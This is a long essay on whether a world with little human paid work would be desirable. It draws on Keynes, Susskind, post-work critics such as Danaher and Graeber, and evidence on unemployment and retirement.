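# Would a world largely without human work be desirable?

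## What the question means, from Keynes to Susskind

A world largely without human work is one in which machines produce most of what people consume and most adults no longer hold paid jobs. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it would be desirable. Supporters expect people to gain free time and independence from employers, while critics expect them to lose purpose, companionship and social standing. Some critics worry more about who would control the machines and the income from them. In the best-known early treatment, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that people in rich countries might largely escape economic necessity within a century. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the debate.

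"Work" here means paid employment. It excludes caring for relatives, housework and hobbies, so a world without work would still contain plenty of all three. A father who gives up his job to look after a toddler has stopped working in this sense, even if he is busier than before.

People who argue about the end of work often have different worlds in mind. One is a shorter-hours world, in which almost everyone still has a job but works far fewer hours. A hospital nurse with two children, for example, works two shifts of seven and a half hours a week, and the hospital employs more nurses to cover the wards. She keeps her colleagues, her professional standing and a salary she can live on. The rest of the week, she is home by the time school ends.

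In a work-optional world, jobs exist but nobody needs one to live well. A nurse's household has a decent income from another source, perhaps a public payment or dividends. She stays in her job because she likes nursing or wants extra money, and she can quit right away if her manager is a bully. Her hospital's night shifts will be harder to fill.

In a redundant-labour world, machines do almost everything more cheaply than people, so human labour no longer earns a living wage. Somebody might still pay the nurse a little for an hour's company at a bedside, but not enough to feed two children. Her family may be comfortable or destitute, depending on what it owns and what the government pays. She can still nurse her own mother, but she cannot go back to nursing for a living even if she wants to.

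A verdict on one of these worlds does not carry over to the others. If the nurse thrives on a fifteen-hour week, that shows little about life with no job, because she still has the non-financial benefits of one. Much of the work-optional world's appeal is that she can turn down a job, but where labour is redundant no employer would offer her one. The unhappiness of unemployed people today does not settle the matter either, since many are short of money and most live among neighbours who have jobs. With a generous public payment, a family in the redundant-labour world could have the same bank balance as one in the work-optional world, but if the payment stopped, the first family could not support itself by working.

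Whether any of these worlds would be good is also a separate question from whether it is coming. An economist who expects jobs to last forever can still wish they wouldn't. But likelihood matters when an argument depends on it. For example, praising a work-optional world is of little use if the technology that is supposed to bring it about leads to redundant labour instead.

### Keynes's essay

Keynes first gave the essay as a talk to student societies in 1928. He reworked it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, as Pecchi and Piga recount in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection of economists' replies to him. The Great Depression was setting in by then, and he began by telling a gloomy audience that the slump would pass. Businesses were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He called the result technological unemployment and regarded it as a temporary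 phase of adjustment.

Keynes argued that the average person's standard of living had hardly changed from antiquity until about 1700, after which capital began to accumulate and inventions to multiply. He calculated that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would reach seven and a half times its original level in a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in what he called the progressive countries would be four to eight times higher. This is less daring than it sounds, because a fourfold rise over a hundred years takes growth of about 1.4 per cent a year and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent. He concluded that the economic problem might then be solved, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

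A richer population might want more and go on working as hard as ever. Keynes answered this objection by dividing needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Relative needs may have no limit, since the standard to beat rises with everyone's income. Absolute needs do have a limit, and Keynes thought that people would reach it sooner than they expected and would then prefer to put their energy into things other than getting richer. Much of the later disagreement arose because he named relative needs but left them out of the rest of his reasoning.

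Keynes said only that the end of scarcity would make a benefit possible. He believed evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle to subsist, and he thought "with dread" of ordinary people having to drop, within a few decades, habits formed over countless generations. His evidence was thin. He pointed to well-off wives whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks, and to rich people with private incomes, most of whom, he thought, had handled leisure disastrously. He described these rich people as having money "but no associations or duties or ties", which suggests that they lacked obligations as much as employment. He felt sure that everyone else would do better with a little experience.

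Keynes introduced the fifteen-hour week only after all this, as a concession. He supposed that for a long time to come most people would be discontented with no work at all, so society should share out whatever work remained as widely as possible. Three hours a day would satisfy most of them and would "put off the problem for a great while". He did not calculate that a society eight times richer would need fifteen hours of labour from each person. He recommended shorter hours as an interim stage, after which people would still face the harder question of how to live without economic necessity. Along the way, he expected people to come to see the love of money for its own sake as something close to an illness, though for at least another century they would have to go on treating avarice as useful.

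### How the forecast turned out

Keynes was right about income. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts 2021) tests his essay against figures showing that real output per person in the United Kingdom was a little over five times its 1931 level by 2011. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, which reuses Keynes's title, judged that the rich countries were on track to meet or exceed his income forecast by 2030. But his forecast for hours was far too low. British men averaged 2,500 hours of paid work a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, while a fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year.

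Figures for the working week leave out retirement, so Crafts, an economic historian, then counted the waking hours that a British man aged 20 could expect to spend outside paid work over the rest of his life. The total rose by 58.4 per cent, from 169,152 hours in 1931 to 267,959 in 2011. Crafts also worked out the lifetime forecast that Keynes might have made, using a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s foresaw. That forecast is a rise of 53 per cent, so on this count British men already have more time away from their jobs than Keynes would have promised them. However, about 69 per cent of the actual gain falls in retirement. A 20-year-old in 1931 could expect fewer than five years of retirement, while one in 2011 could expect more than sixteen, mainly because men were living longer.

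The 58 per cent figure covers only men, and it includes housework and other unpaid tasks, which Crafts calls home production. Married women took jobs in large numbers over these decades and men did more at home, so men's expected leisure rose by only 42 per cent, compared with the 56.5 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected. That figure also depends on what Crafts admits is an educated guess about how much housework men did in 1931. The nurse with two children hardly features in this comparison, because Keynes was writing about men's work, and only about one in ten married women in Britain was in the labour force in 1931.

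Crafts argues that the working week did not shrink further partly because retirement grew longer. In 2011 a man of 65 could expect to live another 18 years, compared with 11 in 1931, and he needed about 1.6 times the savings to keep up the same standard of living. People who want a long retirement therefore have a reason to keep working long weeks before it.

The economists Pecchi and Piga brought together offer other explanations. Robert Frank argues that Keynes defined relative wants too narrowly. Few people consciously want to outdo their friends, but nearly everyone wants quality, and the demand for quality has much the same effect as a wish to outdo others. If Frank is right, people spend some of the extra hours competing without anyone getting ahead, and they might be better off if they all worked less. New products and better medical care have also kept wants growing. Joseph Stiglitz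 adds that advertising can shape what people want.

Gary Becker and Luis Rayo focus instead on the pay people lose by not working. When the nurse's hourly pay goes up, she can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect. But each hour off also costs her more in lost pay, which encourages her to work more. This is the substitution effect. Becker and Rayo suggest that Keynes based his picture of the future on English gentlemen who lived on land and investments and gave up little pay by staying at home. As a modern parallel, they point to the Gulf states, where citizens who live largely on oil revenue reportedly work three or four hours a day, though that is closer to hearsay than to data.

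Richard Freeman's explanation is that many people like going to work. They meet friends and partners there, and might well choose to work more than fifteen hours a week even without the money. He also thinks wide pay gaps give people a reason to work long hours, because getting ahead is worth more. When Freeman was writing, employed Americans worked about 30 per cent more hours a year than French and German workers, despite living in a richer country.

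Which of these explanations is right matters a good deal to whether a workless world would be desirable. If people work long hours because they enjoy their jobs, that counts against such a world, but the pay they would lose by working less does not count against it in the same way. Where labour is redundant, people lose almost no pay by taking an hour off, and anyone with another source of income is in the position of Keynes's gentlemen. So the long hours that people choose now are rather weak evidence that they would dislike a life without jobs.

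### Susskind and the tasks left for people

Keynes assumed that labour would keep its value and that people would choose to sell less of it. Robert Solow objected that Keynes had ignored who gets the income. Discussing Solow's chapter, Pecchi and Piga note that if robots did nearly all the production, wages would make up almost none of national income and workers could survive only by owning capital. In an April lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) explained how an economy might reach that point. The lecture, *A World Without Work*, shares its title with his 2020 book.

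According to Susskind, machines affect the demand for labour in two ways. They substitute for people in the tasks they take over, and they complement people by raising the demand for tasks that machines cannot yet do. If software takes over a nurse's record-keeping, for example, she loses that part of her job, but the hospital can treat more patients and needs more of her time at the bedside. So far the complementing effect has been stronger. Susskind argues that earlier generations were wrong to fear that jobs would run out because they saw the substitution but overlooked the complementing effect.

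Susskind argues that task encroachment, the gradual spread of machines into one task after another, could upset this balance. Encroachment strengthens the substituting force and can also weaken the complementing one. Susskind accepts that there is no fixed amount of work to run out, since a growing economy keeps creating new things to do. But new demand helps human workers only if they do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines, which becomes less likely as machines improve. Once software can monitor patients and a robot can lift and wash them, a hospital with more patients buys more machines.

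Susskind calls the resulting unemployment frictional at first, because jobs exist but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or cannot see themselves doing them. It may later become structural, meaning that there are too few jobs. He expects the demand for human work to decline slowly and says structural unemployment is possible but not inevitable. His argument would be weaker if people still wanted a human for some tasks, as many patients might want a human nurse even when a machine was just as good.

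Recent test results make the question more pressing. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, the best model, Opus 5.5, passed on 21.25 per cent.

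Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour and any project that involves dealing with people, so the index does not cover nursing. Completing a freelance project acceptably is also easier than holding down a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Jobs have not disappeared either. The American unemployment rate was 4.03 per cent in November 2026, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, Baker (2026) saw only limited evidence that AI was affecting the labour market.

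In his 2020 book, Susskind foresees three problems that would arise if structural unemployment arrived. Inequality would grow, because wages are the main way societies share out income. The large technology companies would gain political power. People would also lose a source of meaning, a subject he returned to in a 2023 paper. In the lecture, he adds the problem of contribution, or how people can contribute to society when they no longer do so through their jobs and taxes, but he says he is still optimistic. Inequality and corporate power are mostly worries about the redundant-labour world, and the nurse on her fifteen-hour week would have much less reason to share them. Of these problems, the loss of meaning is the one Keynes had already seen.

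In the book, Susskind proposes a large role for the state. It would tax the people who receive most of the income, above all the owners of capital, and share out the revenue. A new public authority would oversee the political power of technology companies, as competition regulators now oversee their economic power. A leisure policy would help people use their free time well, beginning with schools that prepare children for more than a job. Governments already do some of this when they fund museums or sport, though seldom as part of a plan.

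Many writers would share out the income through a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. Others prefer a job guarantee, a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. Susskind proposes a conditional basic income. The community would decide who qualifies and ask people without jobs to contribute in other ways it values. He thinks an unconditional payment would deal with the shortage of income but leave those who still had jobs feeling that others were giving nothing back. The nurse might qualify by sitting with lonely patients or raising her children. She would have duties again, and someone would have to decide whether she had carried them out. She would be less free than in the work-optional world, where her income does not depend on anyone's approval of how she spends her day.

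## The case for freedom from work

Susskind would still ask people without jobs to do something in return for their income. Most post-work writers would not. They think society should aim to make paid work marginal or unnecessary, and although they disagree about a good deal else, their case usually comes down to three claims:

1. Most paid work is bad for the people who do it.
2. Reform cannot remove what is bad about it.
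3. People could live at least as well without it.

The conclusion follows only if all three claims are true. A nurse who hates her ward may only want a better ward, and a nurse who could never like nursing might still be worse off without work.

### Older critics of work

In his 1844 manuscripts, Karl Marx argued that wage labour alienates workers. The employer owns what they make and decides how they make it, so work that could develop their abilities becomes merely a way to stay alive. Later, in the third volume of *Capital*, he wrote that the realm of freedom begins only where necessary labour ends, and that people need a shorter working day to reach it. The first argument implies that workers could enjoy their work if they controlled it, but the second implies that necessary work is unfree whoever controls it, so the best they can do is spend less time on it.

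Bertrand Russell thought that much toil was unnecessary. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he imagined an invention that doubles the number of pins a worker can make in a day. The world already has enough pins, so everyone in the trade could work four hours instead of eight. Instead, Russell wrote, half the workers lose their jobs and the other half still work eight hours. Economies have usually absorbed such inventions because laid-off workers went on to make new things, which his example leaves out. But he was right that a society can take its productivity gains as free time, and his four-hour day, like Keynes's three-hour day, belongs in the shorter-hours world.

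The French philosopher André Gorz argued in *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988) that reforming work has limits, because a complex economy depends on tasks whose purpose and method people have to accept from a system too large for any of them to direct. Nurses in a hospital, for example, have to follow the same protocols and hand over at fixed times, however democratically they run it. Better management can make such work more pleasant, but it cannot make it something they would have chosen for themselves. Gorz therefore wanted people to spend fewer hours on it and have more of what he called autonomous time, for activities they choose themselves.

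In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt distinguished labour, the endless effort of keeping alive, from making lasting things and from acting with others in public life. She did not admire labour, but she feared what would follow its end. Modern societies had come to value everything as labour, she argued, so automation would free people who no longer knew any higher activity worth being free for. Keynes had felt a similar dread, though he expected people to overcome the problem with practice. Arendt's warning challenges the claim that people would live as well without work, and it is harder to answer than the complaint that they would be lazy.

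### What the post-work writers demand

Kathi Weeks, an American political theorist, calls for a universal basic income and a thirty-hour week with no loss of pay in *The Problem with Work* (2011). She mainly criticises the work ethic, under which a person needs a job to be considered respectable. For *The Refusal of Work* (2015), the sociologist David Frayne interviewed people who had given up their jobs or cut their hours. He sympathises with them but doubts that individuals can achieve much alone, so he wants public policy to shorten working hours.

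Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want governments to speed up automation. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they call for full automation together with a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. Aaron Bastani relies even more heavily on technology in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects solar power, AI and eventually asteroid mining to make goods extremely cheap, and he wants the state to provide services such as housing and transport free rather than pay people a cash income.

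Weeks and Frayne ask for changes that could begin while most people still have jobs. Full automation, by contrast, leads to the redundant-labour world.

These writers also disagree about what counts as work. Weeks draws on the Wages for Housework campaign of the 1970s, whose members argued that cooking, cleaning and raising children are work on which the whole economy depends. She argues that any demand for shorter hours has to take this unpaid labour into account, since time freed from paid work can easily be taken up by housework, especially for women. On her view, a father at home with a toddler is working, and would still be working if every paid job were abolished. Frayne mostly means paid employment. Srnicek and Williams would automate some housework but accept that people may want humans to keep providing some kinds of care, and Srnicek returned to the subject with Helen Hester in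 *After Work* (2023). Bastani gives unpaid work little attention.

### Is work bad for most people?

In *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher 2019), the Irish philosopher John Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they do not always notice. He summarises his reasoning in *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, where he defines work as activity that people perform for economic reward or in the hope of one, and calls it structurally bad. He means that labour markets in most developed countries have settled into a pattern that makes work very bad for many people, and that the pattern is getting worse.

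Danaher argues that work is bad because of a collective action problem. Employers and workers each behave sensibly given what everyone else is doing, but together they produce an arrangement that is bad for most workers. He also considered a weaker claim, that work is bad only because of particular features, but a critic could reply that employers might change those features or that workers might find other jobs. He thinks the stronger claim, that work is bad by nature and no change in the economy could fix it, goes too far.

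Much of Danaher's argument concerns power. Borrowing from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, he points to employers who search bags, test for drugs and change shifts at short notice. The American insurer Aetna paid staff a bonus for proving that they had slept eight hours. Such power matters even when a boss doesn't use it, because an employee who cannot afford to lose her job still has to keep him friendly. Danaher adds that companies have contracted out jobs they once kept in-house, which leaves many workers with short contracts and few benefits. He also thinks work takes over people's minds when they are off duty. Students, for example, learn to choose hobbies that will look good on a CV.

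The obvious objection is that many people like their jobs. In 2015, 63 per cent of British workers told the polling company YouGov that their job was fulfilling, and 69 per cent said so when YouGov (2024) repeated the survey. Danaher replies that contented workers should care about those who are unhappy, and that they could be the next to suffer. That gives them a reason to oppose the system, but it doesn't show that most jobs are bad for the people who do them. His examples of searches and erratic shifts come largely from low-paid work. The argument about power applies more widely, to anyone who needs the wage.

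### Graeber and the surveys

The anthropologist David Graeber argued more simply that a great many jobs are pointless. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he defined such a job as one so useless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence, but feels obliged to pretend otherwise. He expected to find these jobs in finance, corporate law, marketing and administration, and seldom among cleaners or nurses. If he was right, a country could cut its working hours drastically and lose very little.

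Graeber thought workers were the best judges of whether their jobs were worthwhile, and he relied heavily on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. Workplace Insight's *A third of British workers believe their jobs have no meaning* puts the sample at just over 900. But some of the workers who gave that answer may have useful jobs. A plumber, for example, may be very useful to her street without feeling that she contributes to the world.

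Academics have since tested the idea using surveys with plainer questions. *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) used data on European employees, *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and Van Lent, 2019) covered a wider range of countries, and *‘Bullshit’ After All?* (Walo, 2023) looked at the United States.

| Source | Question or statement | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
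| YouGov, 2015 | Does your job make a meaningful contribution to the world? | Just over 900 British workers | 37% no, 13% unsure |
| YouGov, 2024 | The same | 5,889 British workers | 33% no |
| Dur and Van Lent, 2015 data | "My job is useful to society" | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries | 8% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed |
| Soffia and colleagues, 2015 data | How often do you have the feeling of doing useful work? | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries | 4.8% rarely or never |
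| Walo, 2015 data | How often does work give you a feeling of making a positive impact on community and society, and of doing useful work? | 1,811 American workers | 19% rarely or never |

The wording probably explains much of the spread, and all the academic figures are well below Graeber's estimate that society could do without half of all work. Soffia and colleagues also found that the share of workers who rarely or never felt useful had fallen from more than 7 per cent in 2005, whereas Graeber had expected a rapid rise. The pattern across occupations was nearly the opposite of what he predicted. About 10 per cent of refuse workers and 8 per cent of cleaners felt this way, compared with 1.3 per cent of legal, social and cultural professionals.

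Soffia and colleagues suggest that Marx explains why people feel useless at work better than Graeber. Employees were more likely to feel useful if their boss respected them and they could apply their own ideas, so bad management may keep people from seeing the value of their work. But the survey questioned each person only once, and the pattern may instead arise because unhappy people judge both their boss and their job more harshly.

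Walo compared workers who had similar amounts of routine, autonomy and good management, and came to a different conclusion. Among such workers, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because bankers tend to have more freedom at work than cleaners, and a simple comparison of the two groups could hide any doubts that banking itself causes. Dur and Van Lent's list of the occupations with the most doubters is consistent with both theories, since it includes finance managers and marketing professionals as well as assemblers and machine operators.

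So Graeber found a real problem but greatly exaggerated its size. This weakens Danaher's argument less than Graeber's, because a job such as cleaning can be useful to society and still be bad for the person doing it. Jacobin's *Where Did the Bullshit Jobs Go?* (2023) concedes that Graeber's theory may be wrong, but still criticizes the "petty despotism of the boss".

In Dur and Van Lent's study, about 77 per cent of workers said it was important to them to have a job that is useful to society. Those who wanted such a job but didn't have one were less satisfied by nearly half a standard deviation, even after the researchers allowed for pay and other features of the job. This is a difficulty for the post-work side, because people who care this much about being useful may not be happy in a world where their work isn't needed.

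### Better work or less of it

If bosses are the problem, getting rid of jobs seems an odd solution. The economist David Spencer makes this objection in *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer 2026). He thinks post-work writers treat work in general as meaningless, although its quality varies a great deal with pay, autonomy and the tasks themselves, and that they therefore overlook the chance to use technology to improve jobs as well as shorten working hours. He accuses economists who defend work of the opposite mistake, being so keen to save good jobs that they forget people also want time off.

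Spencer also distrusts surveys of how people feel about their jobs. A worker may call a poor job satisfying because she is comparing it with unemployment, while a well-paid lawyer may call a good one pointless because he hoped for more. This weakens Graeber's evidence and the reassuring figures on fulfilment equally. Spencer would rather look at what jobs are like and whether they meet people's needs.

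Spencer proposes less work and better work, with workers owning their firms and deciding how to use new machines. He reads Marx as supporting this, as wanting necessary labour to be enjoyable as well as brief. Gorz would answer that some tasks stay dull or rigid whoever owns the firm. Spencer's programme also faces political obstacles, and he admits that radical change is unlikely. Feasibility therefore gives him little advantage over the post-work writers, whose ideas he considers too radical for policymakers.

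A stronger reply is that workers would still need a wage. Even if nurses own their hospital and elect their managers, a nurse who falls out with the majority must put up with it or find another job, because she has rent to pay. She is free of that pressure only if she can live decently without a job. If workers can do that, bad employers will have to improve or lose their staff, so the right to leave would itself bring about some reform.

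This is a good argument for the work-optional world, but not for the redundant-labour world, where the nurse has no job to leave. The claim that reform cannot remove what is bad about work is too strong, because reform could remove much of it. But employers would still have power over workers for as long as workers need the wage.

### Living without being needed

Danaher thinks that people can find what they value in work elsewhere. They already achieve excellence and make friends through hobbies and volunteering, and they would do more of both if jobs did not take up their time. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, objects that this treats sources of meaning as interchangeable. A fifty-year-old nurse, for example, has built her friendships and identity around nursing, and a rewarding hobby such as pottery would do little to replace them.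 The objection is persuasive for people who lose a career, but weaker for children who grow up without expecting one.

In a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that too much meaning would exhaust people for quite a long time, because they would have to rebuild every institution around AI. But he doesn't expect mass unemployment, and the future he describes is reassuring because people still have important work to do.

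In *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI arrives safely and that people govern it well. He argues that the loss of jobs would then be a smaller change than what he calls post-instrumentality, a condition in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose, whether in a job or outside it. For example, someone who jogs to stay healthy could get the same result from a pill.

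The father who gave up his job to look after a toddler lost nothing as a parent. Even in the redundant-labour world, his daughter may need him to feed and comfort her, though nobody would pay a living wage for it. Bostrom then imagines a machine that brings up children better than any parent could. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he suggests that a parent who insisted on raising the child himself might be "slightly harming" the child. The father could no longer tell himself that he gets up at night for his daughter's sake. But if she loves him, she may want him beside her rather than the most skilful carer available, and no machine can be him. Bostrom's case is strongest against the part of parenting that aims at results.

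Danaher accepts that automation outside work could make people passive and deprive them of achievements. He considers merging humans with machines to keep humans useful, but finds more promise in virtual worlds and games. He builds on Bernard Suits, who argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game means choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but then she would not be playing golf. Games can therefore offer skill and achievement even when nobody needs the result, so they would be available in both the redundant-labour world and Bostrom's.

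On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher discusses Christopher Yorke's objection that Suits's utopia is unintelligible because it is unclear what kinds of games people would play there. A more ordinary problem is that some activities lose their point when they become games. For example, a father who raised his daughter for the challenge would be treating her as an obstacle to overcome.

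Bostrom's own answer concerns a world in which more than labour has become redundant. He argues that pleasure, rich experience and activities that people enjoy for their own sake would survive there, among other things. People could also adopt artificial purposes by setting themselves goals to have something to strive for. Other purposes would come from their ties to one another and to their traditions. If a daughter wants her father to teach her to swim, her wish gives him a reason that he did not invent, unlike the goal of a game, and a machine could not fulfil it in his place. Such purposes depend on other people continuing to want these things. Some reviewers quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complain that he surveys the possible answers without settling on one.

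In Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects a future in which machines do everything that matters while people amuse themselves. He wants drudgery replaced by better challenges whose consequences reach beyond a game, and he does not want humans to be overshadowed by minds that outdo them at everything. On this view, people should not build the perfect substitute parent, or should at least keep it from taking over. His answer fits a work-optional world, or a redundant-labour world where unpaid effort still makes a difference.

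Reserving work for humans to give them a sense of purpose can leave the people who depend on that work worse off. If a machine could cure a disease tonight but was held back so that human researchers could have the satisfaction of finding the cure, patients would die in the meantime. Few people would accept that, though they might well accept a child learning to swim a little more slowly because her father is teaching her.

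## What jobs give besides pay, and how people fare without them

Hardly anyone disputes that jobs give people company, status and a structured day besides pay. Many people who would not let patients die to preserve researchers' sense of purpose still think that an adult without a job misses something money cannot replace, and they conclude that a workless world would be worse. That conclusion holds only if people cannot get enough of these goods elsewhere. Even if they can't, some people might accept a little less company or status in exchange for free time and no boss.

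### The defenders of work

The labour economist David Autor has said that "idleness is a terrible thing" and that work gives people's lives structure and meaning. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, quotes him as one of several economists who praise work in public, although their textbook models treat it purely as a burden that workers accept for a wage. Daron Acemoglu, his colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further, arguing that good jobs, rather than redistribution, give people purpose, and that a fulfilling life depends on them. On his view, the nurse would be comfortable on a generous public payment but would lack purpose. Because his argument is about good jobs, it is a weak defence of the bad ones that Danaher complains about.

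In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four goods that work can provide: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. A nurse might get all of them in one shift. She finds a vein that two colleagues have missed, the patient recovers, the team has lunch together, and her neighbours think well of her for doing the job. Gheaus and Herzog consider the distribution of these goods a matter of justice, partly because most people have to work for a living and have few chances to find them elsewhere. Someone with a decent income and forty more free hours a week would have many more chances, so the argument supports better jobs today but doesn't show that people can get these goods only from jobs.

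Catholic teaching values work for what it does to the worker. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II wrote that people fulfil themselves through work and in a sense become more human. He defined work broadly enough to include the labour of women bringing up children at home. A father looking after his toddler is also working in this sense, so a world without paid jobs could still contain much of what John Paul valued.

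The present pope, Leo XIV, has put more stress on employment. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) applies the Church's social teaching to AI, and a summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life lists the dignity of work among its aims. In Argentina in November, he urged governments to make access to work a priority, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity* (2026). *Definiciones de León XIV sobre el trabajo, la justicia social* (Abel, 2026) quotes him as writing that the most important help for a poor person is a good job. That is plausible where poor people live on wages, but less obviously true where nobody needs a wage to live.

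The American conservative Oren Cass argues in *The Once and Future Worker* (2018) that governments have focused too much on what people can consume and too little on what they can produce. He thinks jobs that can support a family also hold marriages and towns together, and he would rather subsidise low wages than pay people who do not work. If he is right, a survey of individual workers could miss some of the harm from losing jobs, because a town can decline even when every household keeps its income.

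Susskind replies that work is only one source of meaning. He cites a survey of 17 advanced economies in which 25 per cent of adults mentioned their occupation when they described what made their lives meaningful. He adds that attitudes to work have changed enormously. Plato and Aristotle thought manual trades made a man unfit to be a citizen, though the leisure of Greek citizens depended heavily on slaves.

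His strongest objection is that researchers have studied joblessness in societies where people prepare for work when young, do it as adults and retire from it in old age. If most adults had no job, they might find meaning in whatever filled their time instead. The objection is fair, but it also applies to encouraging findings. Contented pensioners live in a society built around jobs too, and some of their contentment may come from having finished working.

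### Marienthal and what the villagers lost

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. As Susskind recounts, the villagers had more free time than ever, yet they borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Men walked more slowly and stopped more often in the street. The women still had households to run, so their days stayed more structured, though many of them also missed the mill.

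Jahoda later distinguished earning a living, the reason people take jobs, from five unintended benefits of having one, which she called latent benefits. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists them as time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and collective purpose, meaning a share in goals larger than one's own. For example, an early shift gives a nurse a reason to get up at six, though she didn't take the job for that. Jahoda thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits.

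The psychologist David Fryer argued in 1986 that lost income causes most of the harm of unemployment. People who are short of money cannot plan ahead or make many choices, and he thought this helplessness wears them down. The evidence from Marienthal cannot settle the matter, because people there became poor when they lost their jobs. Jahoda's own team noticed that families who had kept their spirits up had more to live on than those who had become apathetic. A reliable income would prevent most of the harm in a workless world if Fryer is right, but not if Jahoda is.

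In a 2001 study of unemployed Australians, Peter Creed and S. R. Macintyre tested both theories. According to Chan and colleagues, financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt. Status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. Surveys in Europe similarly suggest that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends, and that when they drop out of clubs and outings, the cause is largely a lack of money. So Fryer seems to be right that financial strain is the largest single harm, but Jahoda is right that it is not the only one.

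### Losing a job and leaving one

Unemployment lowers people's life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain, and the effect grows the longer they are out of work. It affects their daily mood much less. The economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked people how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. Unemployed people felt worse than employed people while doing the same things. But they filled the hours that others spent at work with more enjoyable activities, and over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good.

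How bad unemployment is therefore depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only pleasant days matter, the unemployed might lose little. But people also want to approve of their lives as a whole, and an unemployed person who compares herself with her working neighbours may find that hard. She might not make that comparison in a society where few people had jobs.

The evidence on health is more alarming. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen followed Danish workers whose workplaces had closed. Closures are a useful test because they put healthy and unhealthy workers out of a job alike, whereas people dismissed individually may have lost their jobs because they were already ill. Chan and colleagues report that the workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Suicide and alcohol-related disease were among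 the causes. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the 79 per cent increase means a small number of extra deaths. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so a safety net does not seem to remove the danger. However, these workers had lost jobs they were counting on, and someone who grew up without expecting a job would not go through the same shock.

Most retired people do well without work. In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent changed little, 25 per cent felt worse for a time and then recovered, and 5 per cent steadily improved. No group declined for good, although the study included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring.

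Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring, because of illness, redundancy or the need to look after somebody. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. Unhappiness may lead some people to describe their retirement as forced, which would exaggerate the gap. But mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted group, behind even mothers who had a job but wanted to be at home.

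Retirement also has drawbacks that satisfaction surveys can miss. Comparisons between countries with different pension rules indicate that retiring early weakens memory and other mental abilities. On average, retirees report a slightly weaker sense of purpose than workers, though people leaving poorly paid or physically hard jobs often report a stronger one.

People who go straight from unemployment to retirement are especially revealing, because they are no longer expected to have a job but little else in their lives changes. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that life satisfaction rose substantially among Germans who had been looking for work and then reached pension age, even though their income and daily routine had hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when unemployed people passed the early retirement age, with no significant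 rise in public payments or social activity.

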